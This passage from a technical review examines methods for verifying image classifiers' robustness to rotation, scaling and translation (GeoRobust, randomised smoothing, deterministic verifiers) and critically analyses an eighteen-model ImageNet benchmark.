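GeoRobust then cuts the cube into nine boxes, each with one of the queried points at its centre, starting with the parameter that gave the lowest margin. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the unchanged image has a margin of 2.0, and that the lowest margin is 1.1 for rotation, at −13.3°, 1.3 for vertical shift, 1.6 for horizontal shift and 1.7 for scale. GeoRobust first cuts the cube into thirds by rotation. The two outer thirds become boxes that still cover every shift and every scale. It cuts the middle third by vertical shift, the middle of that by horizontal shift, and what remains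 by scale. The two rotation boxes together fill two thirds of the cube, and the box around the unchanged image fills 1/81. Since DIRECT favours large boxes, the search will soon return to the boxes for the parameter that lowered the margin most.

In the second round, GeoRobust divides the box around −13.3° and, with α = 2, also the box around the more damaging vertical shift. The rotation box spans the full range of the other three parameters, so dividing it takes six queries, each combining a turn of −13.3° with a shift or a scaling. The vertical-shift box is already narrow in rotation, so it takes only four. After 19 queries, the search has tried ten combinations of two parameters but none of three (author's arithmetic).

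### The test on ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with random search and grid search on a ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy. Accuracies are percentages, and the number of queries per image is in brackets (an average for GeoRobust).

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58 (667) | 58 (2,000) | 58 (2,000) |
| Scaling | 59 (679) | 59 (2,000) | 59 (2,000) |
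| Translation | 57 (1,046) | 57 (4,000) | 59 (5,000) |
| Rotation and scaling | 54 (1,096) | 56 (4,000) | 56 (5,000) |
| Rotation and translation | 46 (1,187) | 51 (6,000) | 49 (10,000) |
| Scaling and translation | 57 (1,170) | 60 (6,000) | 57 (10,000) |
| All three | 46 (1,295) | 49 (8,000) | 46 (100,000) |

With all three transformations, GeoRobust matched the grid with about 77 times fewer queries (author's arithmetic). It took 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 251 for the grid and 19 for random search. An even grid of 1,295 points would have only six values per parameter, so concentrating the queries helps.

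Branch and bound helps much less when only one parameter varies. A depth of 6 allows 3⁶ = 729 angles, and GeoRobust queried 667 of them on average. That is almost a complete grid search, so it isn't surprising that all three methods agree in the first two rows.

Unlike random search, GeoRobust and the grid always give results that satisfy the nested-set rule, but those results can still be wrong. The grid gives 59% accuracy for translation, while random search found enough failures to bring it down to 57%, so the grid missed some even with 5,000 queries for two parameters. GeoRobust also gave lower accuracy than the grid for rotation with scaling and for rotation with translation. Wang and colleagues use the grid's minimum as the standard when they check how often each method finds an image's lowest margin, which is reasonable, but that minimum is not the true worst case.

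GeoRobust's column is headed "verified accuracy", which elsewhere in the paper means the share of images whose estimated lower bound is above zero. An image can miss that threshold even if the search found no failure. But the paper's discussion of this table treats a lower figure as a better result, which makes sense only if the figures are based on failures the search found. Wang and colleagues report the two counts separately in their benchmark of eighteen models, and for some models they differ widely. If the figures here are based on the lower bound, GeoRobust's advantage of two or three points over the grid might come partly from images it couldn't verify. Under either reading, the true worst-case accuracy on these images for all three transformations is at most 46%, because the grid also reached that figure and every failure on a grid is real.

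The sample also seems to have been small. Every accuracy in the comparison is a whole number, whereas the team gives decimals for its other experiments, which suggests that it used 100 images here. If so, a three-point lead is a difference of only three images. The difference in the number of queries is still too large to be due to sampling chance.

GeoRobust gives 46% accuracy when rotation and translation are both allowed, with or without scaling. A 10% change in size may add little to the effect of the other two. But adding scaling to rotation alone lowered the accuracy from 58% to 54%, so it is also possible that 150 rounds explore four parameters less thoroughly than three and miss failures that involve scaling. Pooling the results of all the searches could improve the estimate without further queries. An image that fails in any of the seven settings, under any of the three methods,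 also fails somewhere in the full set, so pooling could only lower the 46% or leave it unchanged.

### Convergence with a limited number of rounds

The guarantee that GeoRobust finds the worst transformation takes the form of a theorem. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant K, measured on the unit cube, then after T rounds with n parameters the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

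$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

The error shrinks to zero as T grows, but very slowly when there are several parameters. After 150 rounds it is at most 0.007 K for one parameter, 0.08 K for two, 0.19 K for three and 0.29 K for four. Reducing the four-parameter bound to 0.01 K would take about 100 million rounds (author's arithmetic).

Whether 0.29 K is a large error depends on K. In the invented example, a turn of 13.3° lowered the margin from 2.0 to 1.1, a drop of 0.9 over a third of the cube's width. K is therefore at least 2.7, and the theorem allows an error of at least 0.77. An image whose lowest margin after 150 rounds is 0.5 could still have a failure somewhere. The real K is probably much higher than 2.7, because it must cover the steepest change anywhere in the set, and 2.7 is only the slope between two widely spaced points.

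To cut every range into ninths throughout the cube, GeoRobust would need 9⁴ = 6,561 queries, several times its limit. So the search always ends with at least one box, and probably many, that still has a side a third of the full range. Such a box can be 13.3° or 14.9 pixels wide, and GeoRobust has tested only its centre. If distance in the cube means the largest difference in any one parameter, the error with these boxes is at most K/6. That is somewhat better than the theorem's figure, but reaching the next level could take 2,214 rounds if GeoRobust divides only one of the largest boxes per round (author's arithmetic). Engstrom and colleagues found that failing angles can lie between angles that cause no error, and GeoRobust could easily miss such failures in a box this size.

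This is a limitation of the problem more than of GeoRobust. Jones and Martins show that any deterministic method that finds the minimum of every continuous function must eventually sample arbitrarily close to every point. If a method never sampled inside some gap, one could add a deep, narrow dip to the function there. The method would sample the same points, get the same values and report the same minimum, which would now be wrong. Only extra knowledge about the function, such as a valid value of K, rules out the dip. DIRECT doesn't use that value, so its guarantee applies only after what Jones and Martins call a "possibly very large" number of iterations. The ResNet-50 results fit their report that DIRECT usually performs well with up to about six parameters, often getting close to the minimum quickly and then taking a long time to refine it.

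### The estimated lower bound

GeoRobust's other guarantee concerns a lower bound that it can report whenever it stops. As it goes along, it records the slope between each centre and the new points around it, that is, the change in margin divided by the distance. It then takes the box with the lowest margin so far, with centre c_o, and computes

$$\ell^{*} = \ell(c_o) - \hat K_{\max}\,\bar\sigma_o ,$$

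where K̂_max is the steepest slope it has observed anywhere and σ̄_o is the distance from the centre of that box to its corner, added up over the parameters. If ℓ* is above zero, the image counts as verified.

This resembles the valid bound ℓ(c) − Kσ, but it uses the observed slope, which can be lower than K because the margin may change more steeply between the queried points. It also covers only one box, whereas a bound on the whole set must be the lowest of the bounds on all the boxes.

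Suppose a search over rotation alone has made three queries, with margins of 1.5 at −13.3°, 2.0 at 0° and 1.2 at 13.3° (again invented). The steepest slope is 0.8 over 13.3°, or 0.06 per degree. The best box runs from 6.7° to 20°, so its corner is 6.7° from the centre. The estimate is 1.2 − 0.06 × 6.7 = 0.8, and the image would count as verified. But the model could still misclassify the image between −6° and −4°, because none of the three queries came near those angles and they lie outside the only box that the formula considers. If the true K were, say, 0.5 per degree, the valid bound would be 1.2 − 0.5 × 6.7 = −2.1, and the correct verdict would be "undecided". GeoRobust makes far more than three queries, which makes this mistake less likely but still possible.

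Wang and colleagues state that the estimate lies below the true minimum as long as GeoRobust has located a box that contains that minimum. This condition assumes what verification is supposed to establish. It is also not quite enough, because the margin inside the box could fall more steeply than any slope observed so far. Wang and colleagues note that in their experiments the estimate kept changing after the lowest margin had settled, whenever the search found a steeper slope. A valid bound would never have to be lowered in this way. GeoRobust does not multiply the highest observed slope by a safety factor above 1, as other methods described by Jones and Martins do. Those methods converge too slowly if the factor is too high and can miss the minimum if it is too low.

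The bound also depends on the units, because the formula multiplies the steepest slope along any parameter by a sum of distances along all of them. Suppose that changing any one parameter by a third of its range changes the margin by 0.5, that no steeper slope turns up, and that the best box has shrunk to the smallest size allowed. With angles in degrees and shifts in pixels, GeoRobust would subtract about 0.67 from the lowest margin. With angles in radians, and shifts on the scale from −1 to 1 that PyTorch's transformation functions use, it would subtract about 0.009 (author's arithmetic). If the slopes were true upper limits, both results would be valid bounds, though the first would be very loose. But an image with a lowest margin of 0.3 would count as verified only in the second set of units, even though the model's outputs were the same. Comparisons of verified accuracy therefore need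 the same units throughout, and the paper does not state which ones the formula uses.

"Verified" here means that a search of about 1,300 queries found no failure and that an extrapolation around the lowest margin stayed above zero. This is useful evidence of robustness but not a proof, and the difference affects one of the paper's main comparisons. On CIFAR-10, with size changes of up to 30%, GeoRobust verified 63.4% of images and DeepG, a method that gives a mathematical proof, verified 0.0%. Wang and colleagues take such results to mean that GeoRobust outperforms earlier methods, but a method that has to prove its answer will naturally verify fewer images than one that estimates it.

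The grid search is better evidence, since it gave exactly the same accuracy as GeoRobust in all five tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, those tests varied only one parameter with a depth of 5, which allows 3⁵ = 243 points, and GeoRobust used 244 queries on average, so they in effect compared two fine grids. The shared result is probably close to the true worst-case accuracy for one parameter, but it doesn't show how good the estimated bound is for four.

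### The printed matrix

The scale factor missing from the sines in Wang and colleagues' printed matrix has opposite effects at the two ends of the scale range. With λ for the scale factor and γ for the angle, the matrix is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} \lambda\cos\gamma & -\sin\gamma & t^{hor} \\ \sin\gamma & \lambda\cos\gamma & t^{vrt} \end{pmatrix},
$$

so the actual angle is the one whose tangent is tan γ / λ, and the actual scale is √(λ² cos² γ + sin² γ). For a nominal 20°, this works out as follows (author's arithmetic).

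| Nominal scale | Actual rotation | Actual scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.0° | 0.912 |
| 1.0 | 20.0° | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 18.3° | 1.089 |

The set the matrix describes is therefore slightly skewed, with larger rotations where the matrix scale is below 1 and smaller ones where it is above. At 20° and a scale of 0.9, a pixel in the middle of the right-hand edge would take its colour from a point 3.8 pixels from the intended one. The error disappears when the angle is zero or the scale is 1, so it affects only the two of the seven ResNet-50 test settings that combine rotation with scaling. It is too small to explain the differences between the search methods there, provided all three used the same matrix.

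In the appendix, where Wang and colleagues prove that the transformed pixels change at a limited rate, the scale factor again appears only in the two cosine entries. The correct matrix would add two more terms to the calculation, but both are bounded, so the result still holds. The program could still be right, because software often builds the matrix separately from the paper. A reproduction should follow the matrix in the code and check the shift entries too. On PyTorch's scale from −1 to 1, a shift of 22.4 pixels in a 224-pixel image is 0.2. A programmer who enters 0.1, thinking of the shift as a tenth of the width, would test shifts of only 11.2 pixels.

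### Later use, and methods that do prove their bounds

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) applied GeoRobust to a system that finds the corners of a runway in a photograph taken from an approaching aircraft and calculates the aircraft's position from them. Instead of the margin, the search minimised the difference between a 1,000-metre safety threshold and the position error (threshold minus error), so a negative value meant a dangerous mistake. On 100 images, GeoRobust found more such mistakes than either random search or a gradient attack, for every rotation range from ±2° to ±30°. When contrast varied as well, the gradient attack did worse than random search. These results support the finding of Engstrom and colleagues about gradients and suggest that GeoRobust also searches well on other tasks, though the tests varied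 only one or two parameters.

Theau and Ducoffe state that the theory applies only if the output does not jump as the image rotates. They exclude translation because shifting the image can make the system switch abruptly from one candidate runway to another. A classifier's margin has no such jumps. However, they overstate how quickly the search narrows the range. They report that it eliminated over 80% of the range as safe within ten rounds, and they suggest applying a formal verifier to the rest. But they count as remaining only the boxes that GeoRobust currently selects for division. It may pass over a box only because another box of the same size has a worse value at its centre, and the box it passes over can still contain the worst rotation. A verifier that checked only the remaining 20% could therefore miss failures in the other 80%.

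Lipschitz constants can give a proof if they apply to something simpler than a neural network. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) applies them to the value of each pixel as the image rotates, shears, shifts or changes size. This value follows a known formula, so the method can calculate how fast it can change instead of estimating it from samples. The method evaluates the pixel at random transformations and fits a few straight lines (planes, if there are several parameters) below and above these values. The true value may cross the lines between samples, so branch and bound finds the largest possible crossing, and the method moves the lines outwards by that amount. A separate verifier then tries to prove that no image within these limits changes the predicted class.

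For one parameter, the step that makes this a proof is short. Let J be the amount by which the true value crosses a line, and L a valid limit on how fast J changes. Between two tested points a and b, J is at most

$$\frac{J(a)+J(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}.$$

If the limit for an interval is too high to be useful, the verifier halves the interval and tries again. It computes a limit for every interval and drops an interval only when the limit shows that nothing worse can be inside. GeoRobust does neither, so it can pass an image that has a failure. The verifier will not pass such an image, but it may fail to verify a robust one if its limits on the pixels are loose.

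Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the changes of perspective that a moving camera causes, and tested it on 100 images from each of three datasets. For camera rolls of up to 5°, which rotate the picture, the verifier proved robustness for 61% of images on MNIST, 69% on CIFAR-10 and none on a set of traffic signs, where it often ran out of time. When the camera turned sideways, the share of MNIST images verified fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. An image without a proof may still be robust, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail.

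Durand and colleagues needed 99 seconds on a laptop to compute the pixel limits for one CIFAR-10 image under a 5° rotation. A 224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values, so if the time grows in proportion, computing its limits would take about 80 minutes (author's arithmetic). That would cover only one parameter and a quarter of the angle that Wang and colleagues allow. The verifier would then have to analyse the network itself, and the verifiers that always reach a definite answer can handle only small networks.

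## Certifying robustness by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a photograph and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority gives a range of changes to the photograph that cannot change that answer. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), extended the method from small pixel changes to rotation, scaling and several other transformations, and tested it on ImageNet.

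### How a vote gives a guarantee

Suppose the random alteration is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and suppose the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". Someone now changes the photograph by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. If d is small compared with σ, most noisy copies of the changed photograph could equally have come from the original, so the share of votes for "dog" cannot fall far. Whatever the network does, that share stays at or above

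$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\right),$$

where p_A is the original share and Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, a share of 90% can fall to 61% at worst. It could reach 50% only at d = 0.64, so no smaller change can alter the outcome.

The evaluator cannot compute the exact vote share, so they count the votes in a sample and use a lower limit that holds with a chosen confidence. Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate per image, so a test of 500 images would produce at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average (author's arithmetic).

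The same reasoning works for a vote over random shifts, provided that two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. The ImageNet model that votes over shifts with a standard deviation of 30 pixels had a verified accuracy of 50.0% for all shifts of up to 100 pixels. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, verified accuracy was 0.0%, because the guarantee would have reached only about 76 pixels even if all 100,000 sampled votes had agreed (author's arithmetic). The 0.0% therefore does not show that the model was fragile.

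Li and colleagues obtained the 50.0% by assuming that shifts add up exactly, which is false when the empty area is filled with mirrored content, as it is in their method. A shift of 100 pixels to the right pushes 100 columns out of the picture, and mirroring cannot restore them when the image shifts back. The assumption would hold if those columns re-entered on the other side. For whole-pixel shifts, it is safer to test every one, which works with any fill. Li and colleagues also did this, using an existing method called VeriVis, and verified 43.2%.

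### Covering the angles between the samples

Rotating a photograph by 15° twice does not give quite the same image as rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. A vote over random rotations therefore gives no direct guarantee about a photograph that is already rotated. The same problem arises with scaling.

TSS avoids this problem by voting over pixel noise and sampling the angles. It rotates the photograph to many evenly spaced angles and, at each one, uses the vote to find a distance R within which the outcome stays the same. It then computes an upper bound M on the distance between the photograph at any angle in the range and the photograph at the nearest sampled angle. If the vote is correct at every sampled angle and M is below the smallest R, the vote is correct at every angle in the range.

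To find M, the program measures distances at a much finer set of angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the distance can rise between them. Suppose that the squared distance from a sampled angle is 0.50 at one fine angle and 0.54 at the next, and that the constant allows a rise of 0.03 above their average. The squared distance in between is then at most 0.55, and the distance at most about 0.74. If R is 0.9, the distance stays below R and this gap is safe. Li and colleagues calculate the constant from the photograph. A pixel contributes more if it is far from the centre, where rotation moves the content faster, or if its path crosses strong contrast.

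The fine angles take little compute because the program only rotates the photograph and compares pixels, without running the network. In one example on CIFAR-10, 556 sampled angles with 200 fine steps in each gap took less than two seconds per image. DistSPT, an earlier smoothing method, could not limit this error tightly enough on ImageNet, so it estimated the error from samples. Its 16% for rotations of up to 30° therefore holds only against a worst-of-10 random search, and GeoRobust's estimated lower bound has a similar weakness.

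The method also treats image borders specially. For rotation, Li and colleagues black out the part of the image outside the largest circle that fits in it, about a fifth of the image's area, so that no corners enter or leave the frame. For scaling, the black fill makes some pixels change abruptly as the edge of the photograph passes over them, and the method handles each jump separately.

On ImageNet, the sampled angles must be a small fraction of a degree apart for any photograph with fine detail, because R is small compared with the change a rotation causes. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies at an angle receive the same label, R is only about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (author's arithmetic). A rotation of one degree moves the content at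 the middle of the photograph's edge by about two pixels.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The ImageNet test used 500 images and a ResNet-50. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues started with a network that other researchers had trained to withstand noise, and trained it for two more passes through the data on transformed, noisy photographs. At each sampled angle or scale factor, the program drew up to 10,000 noisy copies, going to the next one as soon as the vote was clear enough. It stopped testing an image at the first angle or scale factor that failed.

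The accuracies below are percentages for the smoothed models. "Under attack" is the lowest accuracy Li and colleagues found with searches adapted to these transformations.

| Transformation | Clean | Under attack | Verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation to 30° | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 2,358 |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 50.8 | 36.4 | 26.4 | 1,201 |
| Rotation to 30°, brightness to 20% | 45.8 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 2,476 |
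| Scaling and brightness, both to 30% | 50.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 | 1,402 |

These figures give lower and upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy on the tested images. For rotation, that accuracy lies between 30.4% and 37.8%, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 scored 74.4% on the same clean images, and the attacks lowered its accuracy to 37.0% for rotation and 49.8% for scaling. Judging by these searches, the smoothed model did about as well as the standard one against rotation and much worse against scaling. Smoothing clearly helped only when brightness also changed, which lowered the standard model's accuracy to 21.2% with rotation and 8.8% with scaling.

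Most of the loss probably comes from the noise, since a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the full range of colour values (0 to 1). With σ = 0.25, the rotation model's clean accuracy was 55.6%, but its verified accuracy was only 9.8%. With σ = 1, they were 32.2% and 20.0%. Verified accuracy can vary threefold with the noise level alone.

Wang and colleagues quote a time of 1,201 seconds for TSS to handle scaling on one ImageNet photograph, compared with a few seconds for GeoRobust. Rotation takes TSS almost twice as long, so 500 images would need nearly two weeks on one graphics processor (author's arithmetic). The ratio of the times overstates GeoRobust's advantage, because Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on a newer processor and it does not deliver a proof.

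On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30°, GeoRobust and a grid search both gave an accuracy of 66.4%, while TSS verified 63.6%. If all three used the same smoothed model, the results are consistent, and the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures. There is no such comparison on ImageNet, because Wang and colleagues could not properly reload the TSS models.

### Which combinations TSS covers

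Li and colleagues certified the following combinations on ImageNet:

- rotation with brightness
- scaling with brightness
- each of these two pairs with an additional arbitrary pixel change of distance up to 0.05
- brightness with contrast
- blur, translation of up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast (32.8% verified)

None of these combines any two of rotation, translation and scaling. Wang and colleagues write that smoothing methods "cannot handle the combination of multiple geometric transformations". This is true of the TSS experiments but too strong as a claim about the method, since Li and colleagues explain how TSS could in theory certify all of their transformations together.

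Their method includes in the vote the changes that add up exactly, such as brightness, and samples a grid over the rest. Adding brightness to rotation lengthened the calculation by only 5%, because it needed no extra angles. Rotation with scaling, however, needs a grid of angles and scale factors. If each angle needed 556 scale factors, matching the number of angles in the CIFAR-10 example, the time for one ImageNet photograph would rise from 39 minutes to about 15 days (author's arithmetic). Translation could also be included in the vote, but the problem with lost columns would then apply to the whole certificate.

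Li and colleagues give two reasons for testing mostly single transformations and pairs. One is the number of samples, and the other is that images become hard for people to recognise after more than two transformations. The second reason seems doubtful for a rotation of 20°, a 10% change of size and a shift of a tenth of the width. Wang and colleagues call TSS "time-consuming and inefficient" for combinations, which is a fairer description.

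### A certificate for the vote, not for the original network

A TSS certificate applies to the majority vote of a specially trained network, not to a single prediction by that network or to the standard ResNet-50. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the vote on each new photograph, which can take up to 10,000 predictions.

Verified accuracy from smoothing is a poor way to rank ordinary classifiers. Li and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50, one trained with AugMix (a method that mixes several altered copies of each training image), and their own version, TSS. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by effects such as fog and snow, the AugMix model scored 25.7%, the TSS model 21.9% and the standard model 18.3%. For the combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast, verified accuracy was 32.8% for the TSS model and 0.0% for the other two. Ranking by verified accuracy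 would therefore put the AugMix model level with the standard one, although AugMix clearly improved the network. Even if every architecture were fine-tuned for the same noise, a comparison of their certificates would depend partly on how well each architecture tolerates noise.

### Proofs without a vote

Deterministic verifiers avoid both the vote and the small chance of error. One of them, DeepG, puts linear bounds on each pixel's value, as the method of Batten and colleagues does. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a faster verifier, reports that DeepG does not scale beyond CIFAR-10.

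Their program cuts the range of parameters into small pieces. For each piece, it finds the lowest and highest values each pixel can take and passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the piece is safe. The image passes if every piece is safe. Intervals are cruder than DeepG's linear limits but quicker to compute. The interpolation weights depend only on the transformation, so the program calculates them once and reuses them for a whole batch of images. It was between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG.

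This speed allowed Yang and colleagues to run the verifier during training, so that the network learns to keep its intervals narrow. Without such training, the intervals can be too wide to be useful. For a network that predicts steering angles from road photographs, rotations of up to 2° gave intervals 180° wide after ordinary training and 5.43° wide after training with the verifier.

The largest classification dataset they used was Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Their best network on this dataset had a clean accuracy of 32.2% and a verified accuracy of 17.4% for rotations of up to 5°. For size changes of up to 2%, the figures were 33.1% and 21.3%. Each certificate took about a second or less to compute, but covered only one transformation.

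They tested combined transformations only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only over narrow ranges. On CIFAR-10, for example, they verified 42.3% of images for rotations of up to 1° combined with size and contrast changes of up to 1% and a tiny change in brightness. None of their tests combined translation with rotation or scaling.

Yang and colleagues argue that probabilistic certificates may be inadequate for safety-critical uses because they can wrongly declare an image robust. The error rate is 0.1%, and more sampling could reduce it, so this risk seems a smaller drawback than the thousands of predictions needed for every photograph. But their own method has low accuracies for 5° rotations on much smaller images, so it would need large improvements before it could replace smoothing on ImageNet.

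Batten and colleagues (2024) and Durand and colleagues (2026) have since published deterministic work, but none of these groups has reported a certificate for rotation, translation and scaling together on ImageNet. The available evidence for that combination therefore comes from searches.

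## A benchmark of eighteen ImageNet classifiers and what its table supports

Wang and colleagues ran such a search on eighteen pretrained classifiers from TIMM, a library of image models. They used the same joint transformation set as in their ResNet-50 test (rotation of ±20°, scaling of ±10% and translation of ±22.4 pixels along each axis). GeoRobust could use up to 150 rounds and 3,000 queries per image.

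Five of the models are ResNets, including Wide ResNet-50, which has as many layers as ResNet-50 but more channels in many of them. Three belong to Inception, an older family of convolutional networks, and eight are vision transformers (ViT, BEiT, Swin, XCiT and PiT, some in several versions). The other two, gMLP and Mixer, cut the image into patches like the transformers but combine them with simpler layers. The table shows eleven of the eighteen models, with accuracies in per cent.

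| Model | Parameters (millions) | Queries per image | Clean | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 1,475 | 64.4 | 10.6 ± 2.7 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 805 | 78.4 | 54.0 ± 4.4 | 31.12 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 1,283 | 81.6 | 49.4 ± 4.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 1,291 | 80.0 | 54.2 ± 4.4 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 1,278 | 79.4 | 53.8 ± 4.4 | 46.2 |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 1,528 | 75.6 | 23.4 ± 3.7 | 19.0 |
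| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 1,471 | 81.4 | 41.2 ± 4.3 | 34.2 |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 1,410 | 83.4 | 49.2 ± 4.4 | 40.2 |
| BEiT | 65 | 1,403 | 83.8 | 56.4 ± 4.3 | 52.0 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 1,363 | 85.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 | 58.2 |
| Swin | 88 | 1,292 | 80.2 | 34.6 ± 4.2 | 13.2 |

"Under attack" is the share of images for which GeoRobust found no failure, and "verified" is the share whose estimated lower bound on the margin is above zero.

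The author calculated the 95% ranges assuming 500 images. Of the 54 accuracies for the eighteen models, 52 are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 images. Li and colleagues also tested 500 ImageNet images, and Wang and colleagues reused their image subsets for the comparison with TSS, so they may have used the same 500 here. The table doesn't show how often two models disagree, so comparisons have to treat their samples as independent. Under that assumption, a difference of less than about 6 points between two models near 50% could be due to chance.

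Wang and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters appear more robust, and that deepening a network seems to help more than widening it. BEiT did best, which they think may be due to what they call bidirectional modelling. They also conclude that adversarial training did not significantly improve robustness.

### Size and clean accuracy

A rank correlation is a simple test of the claim about size. It compares the models' order on two quantities and ranges from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The results for all eighteen models are as follows (author's arithmetic).

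| | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The correlation with size is positive, as Wang and colleagues report, but with eighteen models the 95% confidence interval for a value of 0.23 is about −0.3 to 0.6, so the table can't distinguish a weak relation from none. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.80, with an interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. Both intervals treat the models as a random sample, which they are not, since several are closely related.

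Some of the 0.80 correlation arises because an image that the model gets wrong before any transformation also counts as a failure under attack. Dividing each model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy removes most of this effect and gives correlations of 0.71 with clean accuracy and 0.19 with size (author's arithmetic).

Within families, size looks more useful. Under attack, the large ViT beat the smaller one with the same patch size by 8.0 points, and the large BEiT beat the smaller one by 9.2. Both large models also kept a greater share of their clean accuracy. Inception v4 scored 40.2%, while Inception v3, which has a little over half as many parameters, scored 28.2%. But ResNet-152 did no better under attack than ResNet-50, despite having more than twice as many parameters. The two smaller ViTs are almost the same size, yet the one with 32-pixel patches trailed the other by 17.8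 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that 32-pixel patches did much worse, so this result probably isn't specific to GeoRobust.

Across families, the relation can even reverse. The table below pairs models whose clean accuracies are within 0.2 points of each other.

| Clean accuracy | Smaller model, under attack | Larger model, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 78.4 | ResNet-50: 54.0 | Inception v4: 40.2 |
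| 79.4 | ResNet-152: 53.8 | PiT: 36.6 |
| 80.0 and 80.2 | ResNet-101: 54.2 | Swin: 34.6 |
| 81.6 and 81.4 | Wide ResNet-50: 49.4 | ViT, 16-pixel patches: 41.2 |

The smaller model does better every time, by 8 to 20 points. Across all eighteen models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy under attack is −0.57 after adjusting for clean accuracy (author's arithmetic). But all four of the better-performing smaller models are ResNets, so something other than size may explain their lead. Parameter counts are therefore of very little use in choosing between two models of different families. Clean accuracy is a better guide, but it doesn't help when the models are equally accurate on clean images.

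### Depth, width and the odd ResNet-50 row

Under attack, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 scored 54.0%, 54.2% and 53.8%, so tripling the number of layers made no measurable difference. Depth showed a benefit only in verified accuracy, where ResNet-50 scored 31.12% and the two deeper networks scored 48.2% and 46.2%. ResNet-34 did far worse than all three, but it also uses a simpler kind of block, and its figures look unreliable for other reasons. The evidence that depth helps therefore depends heavily on ResNet-50's verified accuracy.

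In that row, GeoRobust averaged only 805 queries per image on ResNet-50, while its averages for the other seventeen models range from 1,278 to 1,661. The architecture doesn't obviously explain the difference, because GeoRobust averaged 1,295 queries on a ResNet-50 in the earlier test, with the same transformations, depth limit and α (the number of boxes of each size that it may divide per round).

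A less thorough search probably makes accuracy under attack too high, because it misses more failures, and the share of verified images too low. It tends to leave a larger box around the lowest margin, so GeoRobust subtracts more from that margin and verifies fewer images. If ResNet-50 had been given as many queries as the others, it might therefore have fallen behind the deeper networks under attack and moved closer to them in the verified column. The table doesn't show how far either figure would move.

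GeoRobust took 4.8 seconds per image on ResNet-50, or 6.0 milliseconds per query, compared with 5.7 milliseconds on ResNet-152, a much deeper network (author's arithmetic). The total time is close to the 4.5 seconds of the earlier test, so the program may have run its usual number of rounds with fewer queries in each, which would happen if α were set to 1 instead of 2. A misprinted query count would also explain these times.

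The figure of 31.12% is also odd, because it would be 155.6 images out of 500. It may be the verified share of only the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. ResNet-50 classified 392 of the 500 clean images correctly (78.4%), and 122 out of 392 is 31.12%. If so, the verified accuracy comparable with the other rows is 24.4% (author's arithmetic). The match could still be a coincidence, since an arbitrary percentage with two decimals would match some whole number out of 392 about 4% of the time. This explanation also doesn't account for gMLP's clean accuracy of 77.96%, the only other figure that is not a multiple of 0.2. But two anomalies in the same row suggest that the ResNet-50 results came from a separate run.

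The earlier test doesn't establish the correct values. ResNet-50 scored 46% there, apparently on 100 images, and the 8-point difference from the benchmark's 54.0% could be chance. But if the 46% is the share of images with a positive lower bound, it is 15 points above the benchmark's verified accuracy, a difference chance would rarely produce. The two experiments are easier to reconcile if the 46% is the share of images with no failure found.

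Deep and wide networks can be compared without ResNet-50. Wide ResNet-50 has more parameters than ResNet-101 or ResNet-152, but it scored 4.8 and 4.4 points lower than them under attack, and 8.2 and 6.2 points lower in the verified column. The differences under attack are within the range expected by chance for separate samples, and those in the verified column are slightly outside it. This modestly supports the view that adding layers is a better use of parameters than adding channels.

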